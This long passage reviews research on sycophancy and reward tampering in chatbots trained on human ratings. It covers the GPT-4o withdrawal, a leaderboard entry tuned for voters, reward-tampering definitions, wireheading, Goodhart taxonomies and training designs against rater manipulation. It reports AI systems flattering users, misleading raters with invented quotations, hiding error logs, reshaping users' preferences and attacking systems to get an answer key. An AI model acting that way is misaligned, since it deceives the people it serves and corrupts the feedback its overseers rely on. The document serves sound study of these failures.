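OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when user trials look good. It also planned to add an optional early testing phase and give more weight to testers' impressions. In the first account, it said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a longer horizon also allows slower kinds of influence.

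### Compared with the experiments

Williams and colleagues could trace harmful behaviour to the ratings because they controlled what their simulated users rewarded. Wen and colleagues had real raters and an answer key, but the raters were judging stories and programs that didn't matter to them outside the study. ChatGPT's users were asking about their own lives, but OpenAI changed several things at once and published no measurements of how the update affected them.

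Scale matters most for rare harms. With 500 million weekly users, a harm that affects one user in 10,000 would reach 50,000 people a week. A study of 1,500 people would have about an 86% chance of including none of them. Even a trial with 100,000 users would include only about ten, and their ratings would barely change the average. If they were like the susceptible users in Williams and colleagues' simulation, they would also give high ratings. Data from a deployed product can therefore contain evidence of harms that no experiment is likely to find, but the developer has to look beyond average approval to find it.

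### A model tuned for voters

Developers can also tune a model for the people who vote on a public leaderboard. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models, it cited a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. On 8 April 2025, LMArena, which runs Chatbot Arena, responded to questions about the models by saying that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (both statements quoted in Willison, 2025).

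LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons behind the score. The entry's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena also added the version of Maverick Meta had released publicly. It ranked 32nd by 11 April, according to a social media post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

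heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules didn't expressly forbid customised entries. Meta replied that it was experimenting with many versions. Whether or not this was cheating, people learned little from the ranking about the model they could download.

The case is weaker evidence that voters were misled, because these reports compare the two versions' style and rank but not their accuracy. Voters may have preferred an entry that was just as accurate and more pleasant to read. The raw comparisons also don't isolate the effect of length, formatting or tone.

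### How far votes favour agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Meta researchers Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) directly measured one aspect of voters' taste. They used a language model to score how far answers agreed with the user in three public datasets of human choices. They also classified the user's claim, because agreeing with a true claim isn't sycophancy. The automatic grader matched the majority of human labels 92% of the time on a test set of 299 answers.

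The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which the more agreeable answer was chosen, minus the share in which the less agreeable one was chosen.

| Dataset | More agreeable answer chosen | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer chosen | Gap | Gap for invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (users) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
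| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it is for agreement with valid claims. On Chatbot Arena, the gap was 14.2 points when the user made a valid factual claim. The gap for invalid moral claims is more worrying, because a good answer to those would usually disagree. Chatbot Arena's voters also favored agreement more when the stakes were higher, with a gap of 16.3 points compared with 7.8 for low-stakes claims.

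These figures give mixed support to Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that training produces more flattery when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Chatbot Arena's voters write their own prompts, and they rewarded agreement with invalid moral claims far more than the crowdworkers did. Across all claims, though, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more. The datasets differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of who rated the answers.

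Slight preferences among raters can still matter in training, as the earlier calculation for long answers showed. The more agreeable of two answers on Chatbot Arena won about 59% of the time, compared with 55% for the long answers in that calculation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that if a dataset is full of valid claims, raters could have good reasons to favor agreement, but a model trained on their choices could still learn that agreement is rewarded in general.

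### Sycophancy that comes before the ratings

Most sycophancy may not start with human preferences. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The first copy was trained only to predict text, the next was also trained to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and a later one was trained on comparisons between answers. The table shows the average results for the three families, and higher scores mean more sycophancy.

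| Test | Text prediction only | After example answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Sides with the opinion the user has stated | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

On the second and third tests, most of the increase came from training models to imitate examples. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons between a model and its previous stage, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. In the OLMo 3 family, the score for siding with the user's opinion rose a further 11.7 points in the final stage, which comes after preference training and rewards answers for passing automatic checks.

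However, the examples may themselves carry human preferences. OpenAI says it fine-tunes its models on ideal answers from people or existing models. If an existing model had already learned to flatter its raters, a new model could learn to flatter from its answers. Researchers comparing the new model's training stages would then attribute the flattery to the examples.

Yang and colleagues also studied training on fixed sets of comparisons, whereas OpenAI used ratings from a live product. Yang and colleagues' result makes it less plausible that feedback explains most sycophancy in chatbots, but it doesn't settle why the April update was more sycophantic than the previous version of GPT-4o.

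### Released models since the withdrawal

According to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI later trained directly against sycophancy by scoring how sycophantic answers were in realistic conversations and using the score as a reward. On fixed prompts in August 2025, the sycophancy score was 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for gpt-5-main, the model that replaced it. In early trials with real traffic, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

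This is good evidence that the model improved in ways the grader can recognise. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, raises the concern that training against visible sycophancy will eventually teach models a subtler kind. The filter in Williams and colleagues' booking simulation had a similar effect. If the grader that supplied OpenAI's reward also produced the later scores, those scores would be a poor way to detect such a change.

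OpenAI continued to use user feedback in GPT-5. It continuously trained the router, which chose the model that would answer each request, on signals that included how often users switched models, which responses they preferred and measured correctness. OpenAI also acted on feedback directly, making GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it felt too formal. In an announcement that a user quotes in the forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests found no rise in sycophancy.

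Reducing flattery can create other problems. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that sycophancy had "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising answers had become slightly more common, a change that a developer measuring only flattery would miss.

Independent tests have been less encouraging than the companies' own. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including the leading models of September 2026. In each message, a user leans one way on a decision. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and there was no significant trend from 2024 onwards. However, Gubailovsky (2026), in the Russian-language news report *AI Models No Longer Invent References but Flatter More and More*, reports that a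 Stanford study found sycophancy had worsened over the years while many other weaknesses of language models had faded.

The studies may disagree partly because they count different things as sycophancy. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the SmolLM3 model family became 23 points less likely to abandon correct answers over its whole training, while its score for protecting the user's self-image rose by 33 points. Combining such results into a single trend for "sycophancy" could hide these opposite changes.

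Conlon and Schwardmann also had 1,500 people make economic decisions, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and some after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. People rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. Naveed and Fain found that extra sycophancy didn't improve ratings. Both results count against the idea that users always reward more flattery, and make it a little more plausible that users in the GPT-4o trial were responding to something else. But someone dividing money in an experiment may want different things from a chatbot than someone upset about a quarrel, and only some of ChatGPT's users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

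Giving a chatbot information about its user can make it more sycophantic without any further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a profile of the user just before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

OpenAI has also extended its tests to emotional reliance. In May 2025 it was studying emotional reliance but not yet testing for it before releases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation for it in October 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that ChatGPT received on 6 August 2026, includes emotional reliance but has no separate section on sycophancy, so it gives no sycophancy figure to compare with those for GPT-5.

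That card also reports conflicting results from simulated and real users. In long conversations with simulated users who tried to provoke bad answers about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's messages followed OpenAI's policy, down from 96.7% for the previous model. Trials with real users found no increase in undesirable answers. Both results could be correct, since OpenAI designed the simulated conversations to be unusually difficult. Unlike the GPT-4o trial, the trials with real users measured bad answers as well as approval, though they could still miss rare problems. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

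## Whether misleading a rater counts as tampering with the measurement

Suppose a developer withdraws a chatbot because it flattered its users. The developer may conclude that the ratings measured how much people enjoyed the answers, which was a bad thing to train for. In that case, it will look for a better target. Or it may conclude that the ratings would have measured quality well enough if the chatbot hadn't influenced the raters, and it will then try to protect them from that influence.

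Researchers have proposed several definitions to tell these failures apart, often using cameras or barometers as examples. These definitions work fairly well when a system misleads a rater about a fact, but much less well when it changes what the rater wants.

### Tampering and gaming

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed definitions. It describes a reward process with up to three parts: a function that turns information about the world into a reward, the sensors that supply the information, and a way for people to update the function. It defines reward tampering as inappropriate influence on this process.

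A system can tamper with the reward function itself. Users hope that the function will, at least eventually, reward what they intend, as long as certain conditions hold, such as the system not rewriting the function's code. The system tampers with the function if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. For example, some versions of Super Mario have a bug that lets a player run any code by making a particular series of moves, and a capable system could use it to set its own score.

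If people's feedback trains the reward function, a system can also influence that feedback. Everitt and colleagues treat this "feedback tampering" as a kind of reward function tampering. In their example, a system on a grid should push diamonds into a goal area, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the system visits a user, the user corrects the mistake. Two other squares switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The designers don't want the system to bypass the user or step on those squares, but a system that maximises its reward will set both values to +1 and collect rocks as well as diamonds.

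Input tampering corrupts the information that the reward function receives. The function relies on some relationship between its observations and the features of the world that matter for the task. This relationship can vary harmlessly, as when a robot turns its head and its camera points at something else, but the system tampers when it pushes the relationship beyond the range the designers intended. For example, a driverless car might discover a bug that makes its GPS receiver show that it has arrived, and then stop driving.

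A system games a reward function by bringing about a situation that the function mistakenly rewards highly, without interfering with the reward process itself. But the boundary between gaming and tampering is not entirely clear. Everitt and colleagues first say that tampering excludes gaming, but later call input tampering a variety of gaming in which false input makes the function give a mistaken reward.

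### The picture in front of the camera

These definitions depend on what the designers intended. Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify reward function tampering from a standard Markov decision process alone. In such a model, the square that switches the reward for rocks is like any other, so someone has to specify that it belongs to the reward function and that the system should stay off it.

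A purely physical definition of input tampering fails too. Suppose a cleaning robot holds a picture of a tidy room in front of the camera that monitors its work. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, but the picture has changed how the camera's image relates to the state of the room.

Everitt and colleagues suggest, somewhat loosely, that this relationship is the effect that changing a relevant feature would have on the observation a moment later. Spilling flour on the floor would normally change the image, but it would not with the picture in place. This check works only after someone has decided which features are relevant, and that decision can't come from the camera.

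### Six cases

The table applies these definitions to six cases from the theory and the experiments.

| Case | Closest fit | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| A robot hand blocks the raters' view of an object | Input tampering | Whether the designers intended the robot to keep the object in view |
| An assistant hides an error message | Input tampering | Whether they intended the log to show errors |
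| A model argues convincingly for a wrong answer | Gaming, if a fixed reward model supplies the reward | Whether the people it misleads supply the reward |
| A chatbot flatters a user | Feedback tampering, if ratings should measure usefulness | Whether they should measure enjoyment instead |
| An assistant changes a user's tastes | Feedback tampering, if the earlier tastes set the goal | Whether the designers allowed such changes |
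| A model's better answers share an unwanted trait | None | Whether the designers assumed that the trait was unrelated to quality |

The robot hand case resembles putting a picture in front of a camera, because once the hand was in position, the raters saw much the same image whether or not it had grasped the object. But a hand that picks something up will often block the view for a moment, and the designers may never have considered how much blocking was acceptable. They had also asked people to judge depth from a flat image. If this was just a poor way to measure, the robot exploited it without altering it, which would be gaming rather than tampering. The white lines the researchers added to the scene don't settle whether the robot tampered, because they would help in either case.

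Hiding an error message is a clearer example. A failed installation normally leaves a message in the log, and the assistant changes the log so that it doesn't. In Lang and colleagues' other example, the default log never mentions a successful installation. An assistant that keeps this default leaves the rater just as uncertain, but it hasn't changed how the log works. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, only the assistant that hides the error tampers, although the log has no message in either case.

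The persuasive wrong arguments in Wen and colleagues' experiment are harder to classify than they look. Everitt and colleagues say that tampering can occur when a system acts in the same environment that computes its reward. Wen and colleagues' models were trained against fixed reward models and automatic tests, and human raters judged their outputs only afterwards, so the people they misled did not supply their reward. The models learned to exploit automatic scoring, and the effect on people was a by-product.

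If live raters had supplied the reward, whether misleading them counted as tampering would depend on whether the argument is treated as part of the work they judge or as evidence about the story. They see all of the argument, so if it is part of the work, one could say that the reward process received accurate input. But raters also use it as evidence, and an invented quotation is then false information about the world, much like the picture of the tidy room. Selective quotation is more doubtful, since every line is real and the rater can read the rest of the story.

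The same lie to the same rater can also count as either of two kinds of tampering, depending on how training uses the rater's verdict. If the verdict is itself the reward, the rater acts as the reward function, and misleading them is input tampering. If the verdict trains a reward model, the rater is a source of feedback, and misleading them is feedback tampering.

Whether flattery counts as tampering depends on what the ratings were for. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They say this would already be reward tampering if the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to show people useful content. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that flatters its users. But if the developer wanted people to enjoy their conversations, the ratings measured that correctly, and the mistake was in the goal. OpenAI's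 rewards included both correctness and whether users liked the answer, so the GPT-4o update doesn't clearly fit either case.

Definitions of tampering disagree about a system that changes its user's tastes. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a personal assistant that gets its user to depend on addictive games, because someone who wants only the next game is easier to please. The paper measures the assistant against the user's "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". In its formal model, a corruption function turns the true feedback into the feedback the system receives. A momentary misreport and a permanent change of taste are both corruptions, and differ mainly in how long they last. By this standard the assistant has tampered. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, it has tampered only if it broke a condition that its designers relied on, and a games company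 that wanted dependent users would have set no such condition.

Hahm and colleagues' skewed dataset doesn't fit any of the definitions well. They use "alignment tampering" for any case where a model in training influences the preference data in a way that favours undesired behaviour. But their raters had accurate information and judged quality correctly, and the model didn't touch the reward model's code. To count as feedback tampering, the case would have to violate some condition. The obvious candidate is that good answers shouldn't share an unwanted trait, but few developers would think to specify that. Influence on the data can't be the fault by itself, because a model influences the data whenever raters compare its own outputs.

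### Wireheading and the inspector

In *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, Armstrong (2019) argues that any definition of wireheading must refer to the designers' goals. The term originally meant stimulating the brain's pleasure centres directly, and AI researchers use it for systems that take control of their own reward. Armstrong imagines an AI system that gets reward only when a human tester presses a button, which the tester is supposed to do when the system behaves well. The system tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading.

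Now suppose the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the developers want the inspector to press the button and go away. The software does the same thing to the tester as before, but Armstrong says no wireheading has occurred, because the software has done exactly what its developers wanted.

Gordon Seidoh Worley replied that heroin addicts may feel they are getting what they want, and that only an outside judgement makes this wireheading. Armstrong mostly agreed, but said that addicts sometimes prefer not to have the drug. Armstrong also described having a minor addiction to news, which had led to actions that Armstrong knew were unwanted before, during and after. This matters for studies of users because someone who keeps returning to a flattering chatbot may not approve of it.

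Armstrong's argument shows that the designers' goals determine whether a measurement has failed for their purposes, but it doesn't show that those goals also determine whether the system has wronged the rater. The inspector is equally deceived in both versions of the story and would presumably object in both.

### Domes around barometers

In *Defining AI wireheading* (2019), Armstrong tried to say more about what all cases of wireheading have in common. In one example, a weather-controlling system gets a reward for raising air pressure. It could build a small dome around every barometer and pump in air, which Armstrong considers clear wireheading. It could also fill the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, which would be a disaster but would really raise the pressure, so Armstrong considers it a different kind of failure.

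Armstrong defines wireheading as manipulating "some narrow measurement channel" instead of pursuing the goal, so that the channel stops measuring the goal. "Narrow" means much smaller than the thing measured. In his example, a system meant to raise air pressure wireheads by building pressurized domes around its sensors. If the domes grow and merge until one covers the whole planet, the system has raised the pressure everywhere and is no longer wireheading, so there must be ambiguous cases in between. One commenter doubted that these would arise in practice, because no reasonably simple objective would lead a system to build medium-sized domes.

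A channel is also narrower the more it is supposed to measure. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, a system learned to sail in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly. Armstrong thinks this probably wasn't wireheading, since hitting targets is much of what the game is about. Going in circles for points in a city-building game would be closer to wireheading, because that score should reflect many different achievements. By the same reasoning, a thumbs up is a narrower channel when a developer uses it to represent correctness, safety and usefulness than when it represents only whether the user liked the answer.

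The domes also show how facts differ from tastes. If the goal is correctness, misleading more raters never achieves it, because a wrong answer stays wrong even if everyone on Earth approves it. If the goal is to give people what they want, their approval is closer to being the goal itself. A system that changes everything a user wants and then supplies it is, in a sense, like one that builds the dome around the whole planet.

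Another commenter asked why anyone should distinguish wireheading from other ways of exploiting a reward, when the remedy is always a reward that matches the real goal. The reply was that different failures may need different remedies. Everitt and colleagues, for example, look for ways to remove the motive for tampering but leave open how to specify a good reward.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

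Armstrong considers every case of wireheading an instance of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse, caused by optimisation, of the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, and distinguishes four kinds.

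Regressional Goodhart comes from ordinary error. A rating reflects both quality and chance, so the highest-rated answers tend to be lucky as well as good. Suppose quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, with the errors averaging zero. The expected quality of an answer rated 4 points above average is then only 2 points above average.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation leads to unusual cases where the measure no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge may work well in a breeze but read too low in winds beyond its design limits. Raters may judge ordinary answers well but misjudge answers so polished that they show none of the usual signs of error.

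In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy breaks its connection with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Manheim and Garrabrant call one form "metric manipulation", in which someone sets the proxy directly, like a teacher who changes pupils' grades.

Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's main example is a possibly fictional story about colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras for the reward.

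### Whether a misled rater needs a fifth kind

The cobra story closely fits misleading ratings. In Manheim and Garrabrant's account, the person in charge offers an incentive, and the agent finds a cause of the metric that this person overlooked. A developer who rewards approval hopes it will come from correct answers, but persuasive writing can also cause approval. In the earlier example of 100 answers, persuasive writing raised approvals from 70 to 80 without increasing the number of correct answers.

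Whether misleading a rater is adversarial depends on whether the policy counts as an agent. Manheim and Garrabrant note that a teacher who changes grades is a different case if the teacher is working towards somebody else's target. Training could likewise be viewed as a developer's search through possible policies, which can end in a misleading one without any adversary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reserves the adversarial category for a policy that "actively manipulates the proxy", and judges the models in its experiments too weak for that. Qi and colleagues' reward-seeking model, which attacked outside systems to get an answer key, would surely qualify, but a model that has only drifted towards confident phrasing probably would not.

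*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* describes the adversarial category as useful but extremely broad compared with the others. Manheim came to think that it added no new way for a metric to fail. In a reply to Demski and Garrabrant's *Robust Delegation* (2018), he wrote that the other three failures recur when there are several agents, along with new problems of coordination and competition. On this view, a misled rater is a case of causal or extremal Goodhart.

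Demski and Garrabrant give the best case for adding a kind. In their first example, programmers press a button when a system does well, and a sufficiently capable system will try to take control of the button. Suppose the programmers instead have the system submit its plans to a built-in judge and choose the one whose expected outcome the judge rates highest. A plan to corrupt the judge now scores badly, because the judge evaluates it before being corrupted. But the judge still has to learn what people value, and the system may find it easier to change people than to satisfy them. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug.

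They suggest that manipulating people could be extremal Goodhart, if ordinary actions don't manipulate anyone but the highest-scoring ones do. It could also be causal Goodhart, if acting on people breaks the connection between what the system learns from them and how its designers want it to behave. They leave open whether it is one of the four kinds, "a fifth, or something all its own".

Manheim and Garrabrant's definition helps answer this because it requires a goal to compare with the proxy. If the goal is what people valued before they took the drug, the drug raises the ratings without serving the goal, and the existing kinds cover that case. If the goal is whatever people value at the time, the ratings match it perfectly after they take the drug, so no Goodhart effect has occurred. Neither choice of goal requires a fifth kind. The difficulty is choosing the goal, and a list of ways proxies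 can fail doesn't help with that.

Demski and Garrabrant also suggest in a footnote that the problem may be similar to confusing the use of a word with its mention, a distinction philosophers draw. When a developer tells a system to pursue "whatever this person wants", the instruction refers to the person's values without giving them to the system to use, and the system can change what the instruction refers to. They admit that no obvious solution follows from this analysis.

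### When influencing the rater is part of the job

A chatbot is an embedded agent, part of the same world as its raters, and its job is to tell people things. A clear explanation changes what a rater believes and often how they rate the answer, so influence on a rater is not in itself a sign of tampering. It would be if raters were beyond the system's reach, as the usual model of reinforcement learning assumes the reward to be.

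Kumar and colleagues point out that tampering is harder to avoid when the task involves talking to the supervisor than when it involves moving objects. Even innocent help can affect the feedback. In their example, an assistant enlarges the text on a user's screen, which may make part of a feedback form harder to notice.

A system can also tamper by leaving the reward function unchanged. In the grid with rocks and diamonds, a system that visits the user changes its own reward function, as the designers intended. One that walks around the user tampers by keeping the function as it was. So checking whether a system has changed the reward process isn't enough to tell whether it has tampered. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to preserve the conditions that feedback needs.

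REALab is a simulated three-dimensional world that stores a reward as the distance between two blocks, which the system can push around like any other object. In one trial, a system that was supposed to collect apples carried the blocks to new positions instead. The software records both the value the feedback provider set and the value the system later read, so it can calculate the corruption exactly. There is no such record of what human raters would have said without the system's influence, and they may have had no opinion before reading the answer.

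*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay on AI alignment, is more pessimistic. It argues that people recognise manipulation by tracing an action back to someone's free will. If you press a button because someone lied about what it does, the press seems to be the liar's doing rather than yours. This treats a person's will as a cause with no causes of its own, when everything people want depends on their biology and surroundings, including other people. The better a system can predict its raters, the less it will need the idea that some of their choices are truly their own.

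The essay also suggests that the choice of word partly reflects approval, since people tend to call an influence "counsel" if they like it and "manipulation" if they don't. A precise and neutral definition of manipulation therefore seems unlikely, but some cases are still clear. An invented quotation is misleading whatever the truth about free will, because it isn't in the story.

### Four tests

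A useful test for tampering has to allow honest explanation and rule out invented evidence. Researchers' definitions suggest four tests: whether the influence makes the rater's beliefs more accurate, whether it makes the ratings more informative, whether it stays within the range the designers intended, and whether the rater endorses it. The table compares them.

| Influence | More accurate beliefs? | More informative ratings? | Within the intended range? | Endorsed by the person? |
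|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a correct answer honestly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Using a confident tone when most answers are correct | Perhaps | No | Depends on the designers | Probably not |
| Tricking the unwanted inspector | No | No | Yes | No |
| Flattering someone who recognises it and likes it | Often unclear | Probably not | Depends on the designers | Yes |
| Nudging tired Diana to exercise | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Yes, for an AI trainer | Only afterwards |

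A test based on raters' accuracy can permit influence that ruins the measurement. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct, and raters approve 90% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. They wrongly reject 9 answers and wrongly approve 4, making 13 mistakes. If a confident tone then leads them to approve everything, they make only 10 mistakes. Their beliefs have become more accurate on average, but their approval no longer depends on whether an answer is correct.

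The informativeness test detects this, because the gap between the approval rates for correct and wrong answers falls from 50 points to zero. For training, this matters more than the number of mistakes, since a model can't learn from a reward that is the same for every answer. But raters who rejected every correct answer and approved every wrong one would be perfectly informative to a developer who knew the pattern, even though they would be wrong every time. The test therefore protects the measurement better than it protects the raters, and a developer needs to check accuracy too.

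The result of the informativeness test can also depend on whether a developer applies it to single answers or to the whole policy, as with Emmons and colleagues' filtered list.

Neither test can assess a change in taste, such as Diana's new enjoyment of exercise, because tastes have no answer key.

Everitt and colleagues use the designers' intended range as the test in their definitions. This test can cover tastes, because a developer can declare that an assistant must not make its users more dependent on it. But it permits the trick on the inspector, and it would permit a games company to make its customers dependent on purpose. Designers also don't foresee everything, as OpenAI found with the GPT-4o update.

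Designers may revise the intended range in response to what the system does, just as some practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study relaxed a rule that the model had broken. The system's behaviour can then affect the standard for judging whether it has tampered with the measurement.

Under one version of the endorsement test, an influence is acceptable if the person would still accept it after learning how it worked. A rater who learns that a model invented its evidence will usually withdraw their approval, but one who learns that an explanation was honest has no reason to. This version rules out the trick on the inspector regardless of what the developers wanted. It also allows people to choose flattery knowingly, as some surely would.

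But endorsement is another human judgement, so a system may be able to influence it too. In Wu's experiment, some people gave reasons for choices they had never made. Endorsement can also depend on when someone asks for it, since Diana and Bob both object beforehand and approve afterwards.

Two other standards are meant to avoid this by using an imagined person whom the system hasn't influenced. The essay on empowerment discusses a proposal to compare what people want with what they would have wanted if the system had done nothing. Penalising every difference would discourage manipulation, but it would also discourage the system from stating plain facts, which can change what someone wants, or discussing the history of philosophy, which may lead people to change their values for good reasons.

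The other standard is what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. This standard would allow a conversation about philosophy that moved someone towards those conclusions. But nobody can observe the conclusions, and the person's present answers may be a poor guide to them. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to helping a toddler who is confused about the world and will seem to want almost anything if you ask the questions in the right way.

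The essay also considers a test that might seem simpler, which looks at what the system was aiming at and requires that it have no preference about what people end up wanting. The essay finds this test appealing because it fits the ordinary idea of manipulation, but objects that a good teacher does care what the student ends up believing, and looks for explanations that will correct a misunderstanding. Beliefs and wants are so closely connected that a system can hardly aim to change one without affecting the other.

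Kumar and colleagues' standard, the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation, has a more basic problem, which is that no one can apply it without first deciding what was manipulation. The change in Diana's tastes would count as corruption if the trainer's nudge was manipulation, and as an ordinary part of her life if it was good advice.

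## Training designs that try to remove the incentive to influence the rater

A developer who can't define manipulation might still be able to train a system that gains nothing from it. The designs in this section score a system as if some of its effects on the rater had not happened, so the developer has to decide which effects to leave out.

These designs can be compared using an example in which a chatbot answers a question about a long document. The rater gives 7 points out of 10 to a correct answer with a plain explanation, and 9 to a wrong answer with an invented quotation. If the rater had known the quotation was false, they would have given the wrong answer 2. Ordinary training on these ratings favours the wrong answer by 2 points, while training on the ratings of a rater who knew this would favour the correct one by 5.

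### Learning about a preference that stays fixed

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and earns 10 points, while the doctor's earns 1. If the parents agree but the child doesn't know what they think, asking either of them only reveals a fact. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can get the easier goal by asking the mother. The child does better by asking her even if doing so loses a point under either goal, since 10 − 1 is still more than 1.

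Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the learner's actions can change, on average, which goal it learns. A process is uninfluenceable if the goal depends only on facts that the learner can't alter:

P(goal | observations) = Σ P(goal | world) × P(world | observations), summed over possible worlds.

In an uninfluenceable process, the learner's actions can affect how much it finds out about the goal, but not what the goal is. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes still allow manipulation. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a system plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap goals and be rewarded when its opponent wins. The chance that its goal is a win for white is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. The system will still swap, because losing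 on purpose is easier than winning.

Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to make learning from people uninfluenceable. In the first, direct learning, the system treats what the person wants as a fixed unknown and each rating as evidence about it, so a high rating has no value in itself. The system then has no reason to influence the ratings except to make them more informative. This result assumes that the ratings don't directly affect the rest of the world, carry no information about how the world will change, and don't affect the true reward.

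Direct learning also needs a formula for how likely each rating is, given what the person wants. The developer has to supply this formula because the system never observes the true reward and so can't learn the formula from its data. Developers often assume that people mostly choose what serves their goals, which poorly describes someone the system has misled.

Suppose the formula is based on raters approving 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. Each approval then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. The system initially gives the answer with the invented quotation a 50% chance of being correct, and nine of ten raters approve it. The odds become 2.25⁹ × 0.17, or about 246 to 1, which is a probability of 99.6%. But if the quotation would have convinced nine in ten raters whether or not the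 answer was correct, their approval is not evidence, and the probability should still be 50%. Asking more raters would raise the system's estimate further, even though the answer is wrong.

A better formula would solve this, but to write it the developer would have to know in advance how persuasive each kind of false argument is. The forum post *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* proves that in the extreme case, where a manipulator can make people behave in any way it likes and doesn't care who does what, people's behaviour is no evidence of what they want. An observer who can't tell whether this has happened has the same problem.

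A wrong formula can also lead the system to ignore a genuine correction by treating it as uninformative. Even with the right formula, the system may look for information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

Direct learning also depends on the person's wants staying fixed. If Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories counts as a change in the true reward rather than as bad evidence about it, the system again has an incentive to convert him.

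### The reward a person would have given

Armstrong and colleagues introduce the second method, counterfactual reward, with the example of an envelope. A system whose task is to maximise the reward written in the envelope an hour from now can write in a high reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if its task is instead to maximise the reward that would have been there had nobody switched it on.

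In general, the developer chooses a harmless policy, and the system predicts what reward function the person would have ended up with under that policy. It then maximises this reward in the real world.

Armstrong and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid, with money in one direction and a stethoscope in the other. In one version, both parents would say "doctor" if asked. An ordinary learner gave each goal half the weight until it asked, so it went straight for the money, for an apparent score of 4.9 but a score of −0.1 by the parents' standard. The counterfactual learner's goal was set by what the mother would say if it followed a harmless policy of walking to her. It could predict her answer, so it went directly to the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

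This method doesn't need a formula linking ratings to what people actually want, but the system has to predict the feedback people would give in a situation that never happened. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if the causes of people's feedback are stable and work the same way in the real and hypothetical situations. The system may also ignore a correction that someone makes if they wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

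It is hard to say what the harmless policy would be for the persuasive answer. If the chatbot says nothing, the rater has no answer to rate, and if it shows the answer, the rater also sees the invented quotation. The rater could instead read the document and answer the question before seeing the chatbot's answer, and the developer could then reward the chatbot for matching the rater's answer. The chatbot would gain nothing by persuading the rater, but this works only for questions that raters can answer without the chatbot's help.

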